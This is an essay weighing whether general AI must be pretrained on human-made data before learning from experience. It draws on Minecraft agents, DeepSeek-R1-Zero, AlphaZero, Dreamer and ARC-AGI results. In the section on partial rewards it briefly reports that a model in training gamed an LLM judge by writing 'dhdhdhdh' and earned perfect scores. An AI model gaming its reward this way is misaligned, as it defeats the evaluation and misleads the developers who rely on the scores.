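Animals show that some kinds of cognition don't need language. In 1930 the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik let rats explore a maze for ten days with no food at the end. Once food appeared, these rats soon ran the maze as well as rats that had received food from the start. They had apparently learned the layout without a reward, which suggests they had something like a world model. Scrub jays that have hidden both worms and peanuts look for the worms first if they hid them recently, but for the peanuts if the worms have had time to rot.

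Some people who lose almost all their language after a stroke can still do arithmetic or play chess, which suggests that reasoning and language are at least partly separate in adults. But these people had language for decades before the stroke, so we can't tell whether they could have learned to reason in the same way without it. No animal without language has developed mathematics or science. The evidence from animals is therefore strong for navigation, memory and simple planning, but much weaker for the full range of abilities people want from AGI.

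Many neuroscientists think the brain is a generative model. According to a popular theory called predictive coding, higher areas of the cortex continually predict the activity of lower ones, and the lower areas send back the errors. The neuroscientist Karl Friston goes further, and Richens and colleagues quote him as saying that an agent is a model of its world rather than having one. Dreams seem to support the generative view, because a sleeping brain produces sights and sounds with almost no input from the senses.

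The same evidence fits a view closer to LeCun's. Most people can picture a bicycle, but when asked to sketch one, many draw a frame that wouldn't work. Their mental picture evidently lacks details that a photograph would include. The brain may predict abstract features and fill in only as much detail as it needs. Neuroscientists still disagree about how much of the cortex works by prediction and what it predicts.

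Neither reading supports the claim that generative AI has to come first. If the cortex is a generative model, general cognition may well include a generative component, but such brains existed long before writing. If the cortex predicts only abstract features, general cognition may not need to produce full data. Engineers could still need human-made data, because they can't spend hundreds of millions of years evolving a brain that learns well from its senses.

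Machines also don't have to work the way brains do. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, warns that we can't infer how a system solved a problem from the fact that it solved it. His example is whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard when two opposite corners are removed. A computer could try every arrangement and find that none works. A person might notice that each domino covers one square of each colour, but the missing corners were the same colour, leaving 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Both methods give the right answer, but only the person's works immediately on a bigger board.

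A chatbot's success at a reasoning test doesn't prove that reasoning works by predicting text, nor does a robot's success in handling a cup prove that it pictured the cup first. Richens and colleagues also draw conclusions from success, but they require an agent to succeed across a family of related goals, so a trick that works for only one goal isn't enough. Even then, they conclude only that the agent's choices contain the information in a world model, and they leave open whether the agent uses it to plan.

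## Why learning might have to start from human-made data

A capable agent probably needs a model that predicts its world. The third premise of the argument is that the only workable way to build one is to train on human-made data first, then let the system learn from its own actions. Some of the evidence comes from people who tried to skip the first step.

### Agents before language models

In an October 2025 interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy looked back on the early years of OpenAI. Around 2013 researchers began using reinforcement learning to train neural networks on Atari games, and for several years much of the field, including OpenAI, concentrated on games. Karpathy calls this a misstep. Even then he doubted that games would lead to AGI, because he wanted something more like an accountant that could do office work on a real computer.

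At OpenAI, Karpathy worked on a project called Universe, where he helped build an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. He now thinks it came "way too early". An agent that clicks and types at random almost never completes a useful task, so it gets almost no rewards to learn from. By 2025 developers were again training agents to use computers, with much better results, but this time they started from large language models. Karpathy concludes that the language model had to come first, because pretraining gives a network the internal representations that the early agents lacked.

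Zvi Mowshowitz agrees in his blog post *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* that people tried to build agents too soon. He adds that Atari and Universe also show how far a focused effort can get before it stalls. The comparison between Universe and later agents suggests that pretraining on human-made text helped. But researchers also gained the transformer, far more computing power and better training methods in between, so we can't tell from this history alone how much of the improvement came from the text.

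Patel objected that animals understand the world through their senses without reading anything. Karpathy replied that animals don't start from nothing. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within minutes, so evolution must have supplied most of that ability. Engineers can't rerun evolution, but they can train a network to imitate the internet. Karpathy calls this pretraining a "crappy evolution" that gets a system to the point where reinforcement learning becomes possible.

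Patel wasn't entirely satisfied, because human DNA holds about three gigabytes, far too little to specify every connection in a brain. Evolution therefore seems to have passed on mainly a way of learning rather than knowledge. Karpathy agreed with much of this. He thinks pretraining both stores facts and builds general problem-solving abilities, and he would like to remove most of the facts and keep the abilities. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone can separate the two so cleanly.

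If Karpathy is right about the zebra, intelligence needs a large head start. Evolution provided one without any human-made data, so he argues for using human data on practical grounds, as the only head start of this size that engineers have found.

### Imitation as a head start

Patel makes a similar case in his reflections on an interview with Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who wants machines to learn from their own experience. A model that imitates people has what Patel calls a prior, a tendency to do sensible things before it has earned any reward. Reinforcement learning can then strengthen whatever works. He points to models that have won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad and written whole working applications. Their developers trained them against real tests of success, but Patel says nobody could have trained them this way from scratch.

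Patel also points out that people depend heavily on what others have already worked out. None of us invented our own language or legal system, or most of the knowledge behind our phones. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks learning from human-made material is a kind of cheating. It is a weaker defence of pretraining in particular because, as he says himself, people don't absorb their culture by predicting the next word.

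Patel thinks imitation and reinforcement learning are much the same. He treats predicting a word as a very short task with its own reward. But the two differ in a way that helps his case. In reinforcement learning, a system learns only about the actions it tries, while training on text gives a model the right next word even when it would never have guessed it.

The reward at the end of a task also contains very little information. A model may write tens of thousands of tokens on a problem and then receive a single verdict of right or wrong, which carries at most one bit. Karpathy describes this as "sucking supervision through a straw". If the answer is right, training reinforces every step that led to it, including the wrong turns.

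### The arithmetic of a rare reward

Suppose a task requires 20 choices in a row, each from 50 options, of which only one is right. The system receives a reward only if it gets all 20 right. If it gets each choice right with probability *q*, it succeeds with probability *q*²⁰.

| Chance of getting each choice right | Average number of attempts per success |
|---|---|
| 2% (choosing at random) | about 10³⁴ |
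| 30% | about 29 billion |
| 50% | about 1 million |
| 70% | about 1,250 |
| 90% | about 8 |

At a billion attempts per second, a system that chose at random would take about 300 quadrillion years to earn its first reward. A pretrained system that made each choice correctly 70% of the time would succeed within a few thousand attempts, and reinforcement learning could then build on those successes. If training raised its accuracy on each choice from 70% to 90%, its success rate would rise from one in 1,250 attempts to one in eight.

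A worked example can also give a beginner much more information than a reward does. Picking out one of 50 equally likely options takes log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits, so an example that shows all 20 right choices gives about 113 bits. A verdict of success or failure gives at most one bit, and only when both are equally likely. For the system that succeeds once in 1,250 attempts, the average verdict gives about 0.009 bits, and for the random one it gives almost none.

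These figures are less decisive than they look because they are based on the assumptions that the system gets no partial reward, has no easier tasks to practise on, and makes each choice independently of the others.

Partial reward makes the biggest difference, as it did in Avida. If the system were rewarded for each right choice, it would need only about 1,000 guesses. But somebody or something has to recognise a right choice before the task is finished. Laboratories have tried using language models as judges, but Karpathy warns that a system under training will find ways to fool them. In one case the scores suddenly became perfect because the model was writing "dhdhdhdh" in its solutions, which the judge rated as excellent. Developers can train the judge to reject that string, but there will always be other nonsense that it rates highly.

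A curriculum, a series of tasks of increasing difficulty, can help just as much. Trainers could start the system one choice away from the end, where a random guess works once in 50 attempts, then two choices away, and so on. This also takes about 1,000 guesses. But the trainers need a way to put the system into a nearly finished task. That is simple in many computer games but harder on a live website, and often a person has to complete the task first.

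Finally, real choices are rarely independent. A system that has learned to recognise a "save" button can do so in many programs. In the extreme case, the same option is right all 20 times, and a system that picks one option and sticks with it has a 1 in 50 chance of success. Dependence also changes the odds for the pretrained system. If it is right 70% of the time because it has mastered 70% of tasks and cannot do the rest, it succeeds at 70% of them. But one wrong click might take it to a page unlike anything in its training data, and then it could do worse than the table suggests.

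The calculation therefore strongly supports a head start when a task is all or nothing and has no easier versions. Clever rewards and curricula can make the head start much less important. They usually rely on human knowledge too, but a curriculum designer supplies far less of it than trillions of words of text do.

### Minecraft with and without human videos

At OpenAI, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) tested this directly in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*. They wanted an agent to play the video game Minecraft with an ordinary mouse and keyboard. The internet has an enormous number of Minecraft videos, but they don't show which keys the players pressed.

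The researchers first paid people to play while software recorded their key presses and mouse movements. They used about 2,000 hours of these recordings to train a model that infers each action from the video frames before and after it. The model identified key presses with about 91% accuracy. The researchers used it to label the players' actions in about 70,000 hours of web video, then trained a second model on the labeled video to predict a player's next action from the game so far.

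Without any reward, this second model could chop down trees and turn the wood into planks. It occasionally made a crafting table, on average 0.19 times per hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the paid players. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train different versions to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, which usually takes a skilled player more than 20. They rewarded the agent for each item along the way, from logs to iron to diamonds.

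| Starting point | Result of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Random network | Almost no reward; never learned to collect logs reliably |
| Model trained on the web videos | Learned to mine iron ore and make a furnace, but not to smelt the iron |
| The same model after extra training on videos of the early game | Made iron pickaxes in over 80% of games, found diamonds in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% |

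People given ten minutes and the same goal managed these three things in 57%, 15% and 12% of games. The best agent did better than they did at the first, about as well at the second and clearly worse at the third.

This is much better evidence than the story of Universe, because the agents faced the same game and the same rewards. It also shows that partial rewards don't help if the agent can't reach the first one. To collect one log, a player who is already facing a tree has to hold down the attack button for 60 consecutive steps, each lasting a twentieth of a second. A system that chose at random, with even odds, whether to press the button at each step would succeed about once in 10¹⁸ attempts.

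The head start had to be good enough, too. Baker and colleagues think the second agent failed to smelt iron because the pretrained model was so unlikely to do it that the agent was hardly ever rewarded for it. An agent also had to keep its pretrained skills. In another run, the researchers removed a penalty that had kept the agent's behaviour close to the pretrained model's. That agent got no further than the first few items, probably because it forgot its other skills before it could use them.

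"Video PreTraining" describes some Minecraft tasks as impossible to learn from scratch by reinforcement learning, but that is true only of the methods and controls it used. An agent acting at random is unlikely to collect a log, mostly because it has to choose the same action 60 times in a row, and simpler controls can remove that obstacle. DreamerV3 later learned to find diamonds without human examples, although it used simpler controls.

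The experiment also gives mixed support to the claim that generative AI has to come first. The agent relied on human-made data, but it learned to predict key presses and mouse movements. For Minecraft, at least, human-made data could provide the head start without a model that generates text or video.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to show that a model could learn to reason without human examples. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, that learned to solve mathematical, programming and logic problems by reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek skipped the usual first step of showing the model worked solutions, partly because the researchers suspected that human ways of reasoning might limit the model.

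For each question, the model wrote 16 solutions, and a program gave each one a reward for a correct final answer and for using the right format. The training method then compared each reward with the others in its group:

*A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group*

Here *r* is a solution's reward and *A* is its advantage, which determines how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from that solution. If we ignore the reward for format, and one solution in 16 is correct, that solution has an advantage of about 3.9 and the others have about −0.26, so the model becomes more likely to repeat the correct one.

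The model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for school pupils, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When it answered each question 16 times and gave its most common answer, it scored 86.7%. It also started writing much longer solutions, checking its work and trying other approaches. DeepSeek's finished model, R1, did learn from worked examples. It scored 79.8%, only slightly above 77.9%, but its solutions were easier to read.

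R1-Zero is good evidence that a model can learn to reason well without people first writing out solutions for it, but much weaker evidence that it can do so without human-made data. The "zero" refers only to the missing worked examples. R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had already been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that these contained much mathematics and code, including many examples of step-by-step reasoning. Some of the web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues believe this material enabled the base model to produce plausible solutions, which reinforcement learning could then select and improve.

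The starting score shows how much this helped. If a model has a 15.6% chance of solving a problem, it will succeed at least once in a group of 16 attempts about 93% of the time, so R1-Zero began with a fairly steady supply of rewards. The pretrained system in the 20-choice example would get a success in only about one group in 79, and a random one would in practice never get one. R1-Zero also depended on people for its training questions, which needed answers that a program could check.

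### Whether rewards add new abilities

If reinforcement learning only brings out abilities that a model already has, human-made data matters even more than R1-Zero suggests. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether this is the case by giving models many attempts at each problem and measuring pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts.

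Pass@k can rank two models differently depending on *k*. A model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% however many attempts it gets. A model with a 2% chance of solving each problem on each attempt scores only 2% on pass@1, but about 92% on pass@128, because it solves most of the problems at least once in 128 attempts.

Something similar happened in the experiments. Yue and colleagues trained a model with seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, and tested it on competition problems that it hadn't seen in training:

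| Steps of reinforcement learning | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the model's chance of solving a problem on one attempt, but slightly reduced the number of problems it could solve at all. In another comparison, a base model given many attempts solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems from 2024. The trained version solved 19, all among those 23. The researchers also read some of the solutions to the hardest problems and found that the base model had usually reasoned its way to the answer at least once, so most of its successes were not lucky guesses.

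By contrast, a model trained to imitate long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues think the difference arises because reinforcement learning can only work with what the model already produces. They call the pretrained prior a "double-edged sword". It makes learning possible, because there are too many possible texts to search at random, but solutions that stray far from it are mostly nonsense and earn no reward.

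Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trace part of the problem to the formula for the advantage. If a question is just beyond the model's ability and all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the group's average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

To remedy this, they found problems that a model solved rarely or not at all in 256 attempts. In each of three rounds, they had the model imitate a teacher's solutions to 20 of these problems, then continued with ordinary reinforcement learning. Across five models, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5 points. So the limit that Yue and colleagues found isn't fixed. But because the new solutions came partly from a teacher,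 the result suggests that a little imitation can help a lot, more than that models can do without it.

The results in Yang's *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) are closer to the original finding. Yang compared 20 published models with the versions they had started from, all of which could already reason at length. Much of the improvement came from finishing within the permitted number of tokens or getting the right answer more consistently. Problems that only the trained model could solve added at most 2.1 percentage points. When Yang looked more closely at 144 physics problems that had seemed to be of this kind, only about five still qualified. In a separate small experiment, Yang gave a model hints about how to set up physics problems that it almost never solved. Its results on new problems were not measurably better than with ordinary reinforcement learning, so outside help doesn't always work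 as well as it did for Cai and colleagues.

Other researchers report that longer reinforcement learning increased the range of problems a model can solve, and both Yang and Cai and colleagues cite such work. The models tested were small. Yang's largest had 32 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-V3-Base has 671 billion. Most of the tests also involve problems with short, checkable answers. The results might not hold for the largest systems or for agents that work on a task for days.

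Greater consistency may also matter more than it sounds. In the 20-choice example, a system that gets each choice right 70% of the time has only an 18% chance of succeeding within 256 attempts. At 90% per choice, it is almost certain to succeed. Reinforcement learning might therefore extend what a system can do over long tasks even if it only makes familiar steps more reliable.

### First to work, but perhaps not the only way

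For open-ended work on a computer, such as writing software or using websites, pretraining on human-made data was the first approach that worked well. The experiments suggest that this is partly because a system needs some early successes before it can learn from rewards, and imitation is an easy way to get them. This is good evidence that pretraining has a large practical advantage for anyone who wants to build cognitive AI quickly.

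Other methods could still work, since the failures in Universe and Minecraft tested only particular methods with particular amounts of computing power. Laboratories also had vast amounts of nearly free text, so they had little reason to spend billions on finding a different head start. A system might get its early successes from tasks that gradually get harder, from practice in simulations, or from a model of the physical world like V-JEPA 2, although V-JEPA 2 also learned from videos that people had made.

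Human-made data would be strictly necessary only if none of these could ever produce enough early successes, and even Patel doesn't believe that. He thinks somebody will probably find a general method that starts with no knowledge. He expects it to outperform the best systems trained before it, as AlphaZero, which learned the board game Go without human examples, outperformed AlphaGo, which had started from human games. But he doubts it will arrive in time to build the first AGI.

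## Systems that learned without human examples

Several machines have learned difficult skills without human examples, and a few became better than any person. This makes the third premise much harder to defend. But nearly all of these machines learned games or puzzles, so it isn't obvious how well the same methods would work on other tasks.

### From AlphaGo to MuZero

DeepMind first trained a network for AlphaGo to predict the moves in about 160,000 games by strong human players on an internet server, then improved it by making it play against itself. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of his generation, by four games to one.

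AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, saw no human games. Its network started out choosing moves more or less at random. For each position, the network gave every legal move a probability and estimated who would win. A search program used these guesses to look several moves ahead, which usually gave a better idea of the best move than the network had by itself. Apart from a small term that discourages extreme values, training tried to minimise

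*(z − v)² − Σₐ π(a) · ln p(a)*

Here *v* is the result the network predicted and *z* is the actual result, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The network gave move *a* the probability *p(a)*, and *π(a)* is the share of the search that went into that move. If the network gave a move a probability of 20% and 60% of the search went into it, training would push the probability towards 60%. The next search started from these better guesses. The search thus replaced the human examples that AlphaGo had learned from.

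Self-play also avoids the problem of rare rewards. When two equally bad Go players meet, one of them still wins, so every game provides some evidence about which moves work. The opponent improves at the same rate as the player, which creates a curriculum without anyone having to design it.

After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee. That comparison is a little unfair because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network, so DeepMind trained the same kind of network to predict human moves. This network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught one overtook it within a day. After 40 days of training, a larger AlphaGo Zero won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, a program of similar design that had first been trained on human games.

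AlphaZero then applied one method to Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. It overtook the leading chess program, Stockfish, after four hours of training. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the training games, however, and a single chip would have needed more than two years. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew the rest. Critics complained that the match conditions handicapped Stockfish, and DeepMind later ran a longer match, which AlphaZero also won comfortably. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero examined only 80,000 chess positions a second, against Stockfish's 70 million, so it must have been much better at choosing which to examine. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning in games, AlphaZero was also slightly stronger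 at Go than AlphaGo Zero.

AlphaZero was still given the rules, which it needed to look ahead. MuZero, from 2019, learned its own model of each game and used it to search. The model predicted rewards, good moves and the likely winner without reproducing the board, so it was closer to LeCun's abstract predictors than to a video generator. MuZero matched AlphaZero at all three board games and also learned dozens of Atari games. It still needed a working copy of each game to supply the legal moves in the current position and the winner.

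AlphaGo Zero used none of the human games that AlphaGo learned from, although Go seems to follow the order that the third premise predicts, with human examples first and learning from experience afterwards. DeepMind did learn from AlphaGo that neural networks and search work well together, and it used that knowledge to build AlphaGo Zero. But it might have learned the same thing from a self-taught program if it had tried one first.

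In the early 1990s, more than 20 years before AlphaGo learned to imitate human players, Gerald Tesauro at IBM built TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that learned by playing against itself. Even a version given only the positions of the pieces played about as well as his earlier program Neurogammon, which had learned from expert moves. Later versions, which also used hand-designed descriptions of the board, played nearly as well as the best humans. The dice probably helped by leading the program into positions it would not otherwise have reached.

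DeepMind's work on the strategy game StarCraft II is the best evidence on the other side. A player commands dozens of units at once and may take thousands of actions before learning who won. DeepMind's system, AlphaStar, started by imitating recorded human games and reached the top league in 2019. DeepMind also trained a version without any human data, and it was far weaker than a version that had only imitated people. So a simulator and a clear winner weren't enough to replace human data, at least with the amount of training DeepMind gave it.

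But OpenAI Five learned Dota 2, a complicated team game, from self-play without human recordings, and beat the reigning world champions in 2019. StarCraft therefore doesn't show that all complicated games require human examples. OpenAI Five needed about ten months of training, and its developers designed many small rewards to guide it, much as Baker and colleagues did in Minecraft.

### Dreamer's route to diamonds

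Minecraft is a better test than board games because the player has to explore a large world, and because researchers have tried it with and without human examples. DreamerV3 learned from its own play. It compressed each screen image into a short code and trained a world model to predict the next code and reward after each action. Then it practised inside that model, trying long sequences of actions without playing the real game.

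*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that DreamerV3 was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch. The researchers ran it on more than 150 tasks with the same settings. Training a Minecraft agent took a single graphics chip, a tiny amount of hardware compared with what language models use. The agent found diamonds only occasionally, but the agent Baker and colleagues trained from scratch by reinforcement learning had rarely collected even a log.

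The two agents played under different conditions. Baker and colleagues' agent had to hold down a mouse button to break a block and drag items around a grid to make a tool. DreamerV3 could break blocks much faster and make a tool with one command. It also had 30 minutes per game instead of ten. Both agents received rewards for collecting the items needed on the way to a diamond, so people had told them which intermediate steps mattered.

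DreamerV3's world model also learned to reconstruct the screen images, so it was generative even in the strict sense. DreamerV3 is evidence against the claim that a useful generative model requires human-made data, but not evidence that an agent can do without a generative model.

The next version, Dreamer 4, went back to human data. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, explains that the agent learned its world model from 2,500 hours of people playing Minecraft, then imitated human players before practising inside the model. The overview compares this process to the way language models are trained. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) reports that Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds without practising in the real game, and that, using a hundredth of the data, it did much better than Baker and colleagues' comparable agent.

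Dreamer 4 is therefore evidence that human examples help, even for a research group that had already succeeded without them. It is weaker evidence that language models help, because agents trained to imitate human players did better when they started from the Minecraft world model than when they started from Gemma 3, one of Google's language models.

### Very small models on abstract puzzles

The ARC-AGI puzzles test whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. Each puzzle shows several pairs of coloured grids in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with red. The first set, ARC-AGI-1, appeared in 2019, and a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, appeared in 2025.

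In 2025 some very small networks did surprisingly well on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model, which has seven million parameters and only two layers. It keeps a draft answer and a separate set of working notes, both stored as numbers. The network updates the notes several times, uses them to revise the answer, then repeats the process. It solved 45% of the ARC-AGI-1 test puzzles and 8% of those in ARC-AGI-2, more than language models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

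| System | Parameters | Pretraining on text | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 27 million | None | about 40% | – |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | None | about 45% | about 8% |
| CompressARC | Far fewer | None | about 20–34% | about 4% |

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model came first and had two networks that worked at different speeds, an idea its developers took from the brain. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) gives the model's score on ARC-AGI-1 as 40.3%. Jolicoeur-Martineau got better results with one network, so using two was probably not what made the earlier model work.

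CompressARC is the purest case because it trains on one puzzle at a time and uses no outside data. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, gave the system's developers an award. CompressARC looks for the shortest description of the puzzle's grids, on the principle that a short description will probably capture the rule. It therefore supports the link between compression and intelligence without needing a library of human text.

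The two larger models did learn from human examples, but only from about a thousand human-made puzzles and many altered copies of them. They also trained on the example grids from the test puzzles, though not the answers, so a network could practise at length on the rules it would face. Each kind of problem needed its own trained network, so a Tiny Recursive Model trained on Sudoku can't solve ARC-AGI puzzles.

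Language models have since moved far ahead on both sets of puzzles, but some of that improvement may come from practice. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the foundation's third test, suggests that leading models have trained on huge numbers of similar puzzles. In one case, Google's Gemini 3 received a puzzle as grids of numbers and correctly named the colour that ARC-AGI assigns to each number, although its instructions mentioned neither the test nor the colour code.

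### Unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares and gets no instructions, not even a goal. The games avoid words, numbers and cultural symbols such as keys, so knowledge from the internet helps little. This makes the test useful for comparing systems that started from human-made text with systems that didn't.

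The foundation held a preview contest in the summer of 2025, with three hidden games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) lists these results:

| Entry | Language model? | Levels completed | Actions per completed level | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | No | 18 | about 14,200 | 12.58% |
| Blind Squirrel | No | 13 | about 8,400 | 6.71% |
| Explore It Till You Solve It | No | 12 | about 23,200 | 3.64% |
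| GuidedRandomAgent | No | 11 | about 3,600 | 2.24% |
| Fluxonian | Yes | 5 | about 2,400 | 8.04% |
| Play Zero Agent | Yes | 5 | about 1,400 | 4.37% |
| Tomas Engine | Yes, but it often crashed | 1 | 79 | 3.70% |

The four entries without a language model completed the most levels. StochasticGoose, the winner, used a small image-recognition network that learned during play which actions would change the screen. In one of the public games it made nearly 350 useless clicks, then learned what was clickable and focused its clicks there.

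However, this success came mostly from persistence. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) explains that the contest ranked entries by levels completed and allowed up to 96,000 actions per game. The score in the last column also depends on how many actions an entry used compared with a person, and Fluxonian's language model came second on that score. *ARC-AGI-3* describes both top entries as searching widely in the hope of finding a winning combination.

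The foundation then made the full test much harder to win that way. If a person completes a level in *h* actions and the machine takes *a*, the machine's score for the level is

*min(1.15, h/a)²*

A machine that takes ten times as many actions as a person therefore gets 1%, although the official test stops a machine after five times the typical human number. Later levels count for more, so a machine that completes only the first of five levels, in as many actions as a person typically needs, earns about 6.7%.

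At the release in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, the best among the leading models. According to the foundation, people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. An average person would not necessarily finish them all.

Six months later GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, carries forward only the notes a model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness, so memory mattered more than how long it reasoned about each move.

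The Standard result is fairer for comparing models. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% under those conditions, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, so Astra's 62.7% was a very large improvement. The higher score is a better guide to what a complete system can do. In the Provider Adapter harness, at maximum reasoning effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the typical successful person on 96% of levels.

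Even some of the people who had won without a language model later switched to one. ARC Prize reports that all three winners of its first milestone prize for open-source entries, in June 2026, used models trained on text or on text and images. Tufa Labs, the team behind StochasticGoose, won first place with a new system in which a language model writes code to investigate each game. The team found that hand-made tools hindered the model, and that most of its gains came from better base models and from giving the model images of the game.

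This is fairly good evidence for the third premise, because training on human-made data turned out to be useful even in games designed to make human culture irrelevant. But there could be other explanations, since OpenAI has spent vastly more on Astra than anyone has spent on a network like StochasticGoose, and Astra's later training may have included many games of its own. No one has tested a system with no human-made data using the same resources. ARC Prize also warns that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI.

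### Sutton's and Silver's programmes

Two new companies want to run the missing experiment. Sutton founded one of them, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. They described their plans in *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, an interview with the investment firm Sequoia Capital. Sutton had also talked to the firm about funding. He and Javed start from what they call the big world hypothesis, the idea that the world is far more complicated than any mind in it, partly because it contains other minds. On this view, every mind has to rely on rough approximations and keep correcting them for the part of the world it is in.

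They object to human-made simulators for the same reason. Their example is a drone that steers by echoes, like a bat. Engineers could build a simulator for it, but they would first have to understand the problem and then fix the simulator whenever it was wrong. Javed wants the drone to learn its own simulator from experience, so it can make the corrections itself.

Sutton set out a 12-step research plan in 2022. An early step is continual deep learning, and later steps cover how an agent finds its own abstractions, such as "fly to another city", and plans with them. To stop new learning from overwriting old, Sutton would give each weight, or adjustable number in the network, its own learning speed, so that most weights would hardly change when the system learned something new. He would also keep adding units with random weights and use training to determine which to keep, as his group's continual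 backprop algorithm does.

Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", but the evidence doesn't yet support this. The published experiments with continual backprop mainly addressed a related problem, networks gradually losing the ability to learn anything new. A network could keep that ability and still forget what it had learned. Sutton hopes to have a much better method in the next couple of years.

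He also claimed that nobody has built a system that learns a model of the world and plans with it. MuZero seems to be a clear counterexample, but Javed immediately narrowed the claim to models built on abstractions that the system discovered for itself. The narrower claim is more reasonable, since MuZero plans one move at a time, while a person planning a trip doesn't think in muscle movements.

Sutton is less opposed to human data than his reputation suggests. He says prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", and he puts language models at 20 to 25% of intelligence. He and Javed object to freezing a model's weights once people start using it, not to pretraining. Astra's notes on its games show that a frozen model can still pick up new rules, but it loses them once the notes are gone. A system that began with human text and kept learning would meet most of Oak Lab's demands and leave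 the third premise intact.

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, thinks language models are limited because they depend on human knowledge. He left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* quotes his aim of building a superintelligence that "self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". In a 2025 paper, he and Richard Sutton predicted that AI systems' own experience would eventually provide far more training data than people have produced.

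Investors gave David Silver's company $1.1 billion in April to try this, at a valuation of $5 billion, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. The company has since agreed to use Google's data centres, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*. It had no established commercial product in April, according to Exame's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás da startup bilionária de IA* (2026), and by the autumn it seems not to have shown the public a working system either. Three of the six people who joined as "cofounders" had worked on AlphaStar, so they know better than most how badly a system can perform without human examples.

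### What the successes have in common

All these systems learned in places where failure had little consequence. AlphaGo Zero could play about 19 games a second and start again after each one. A system that learned office work by the same method would take far longer. If 1,000 copies worked day and night on tasks that took an hour, they would complete 4.9 million attempts in about seven months. If each task took a week, the same number of attempts would take about 94 years, and the mistakes would affect real customers.

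These systems also had a dependable measure of success. A Go program can count the score at the end of a game, but nobody can give a system an equally clear score for advising a friend or choosing a research topic. Mathematics is somewhere in between. Sutton puts it alongside Go because the permitted steps are known, and a program can check a formal proof without human help. A machine might therefore learn to prove theorems from scratch, but it would still need some way to tell which theorems were worth proving.

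The last difference is that most of life requires coordinating with other people. In a two-player game that one side must lose, a perfect strategy is safe against any opponent, so a program can find it without ever playing a person. But cars that learned to drive only by practising with one another might all settle on the left side of the road, which would work until they had to drive in France, where people drive on the right. Languages, laws and manners are also conventions, so a program could not learn English through self-play alone.

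Any system that works among people must therefore learn from people at some stage. Javed accepts this and expects his agents to encounter human culture as part of their experience. But they could encounter it after learning to explore, remember and plan, as children largely do. If that worked, the finished system would still need human-made data, but the data wouldn't have to come first.

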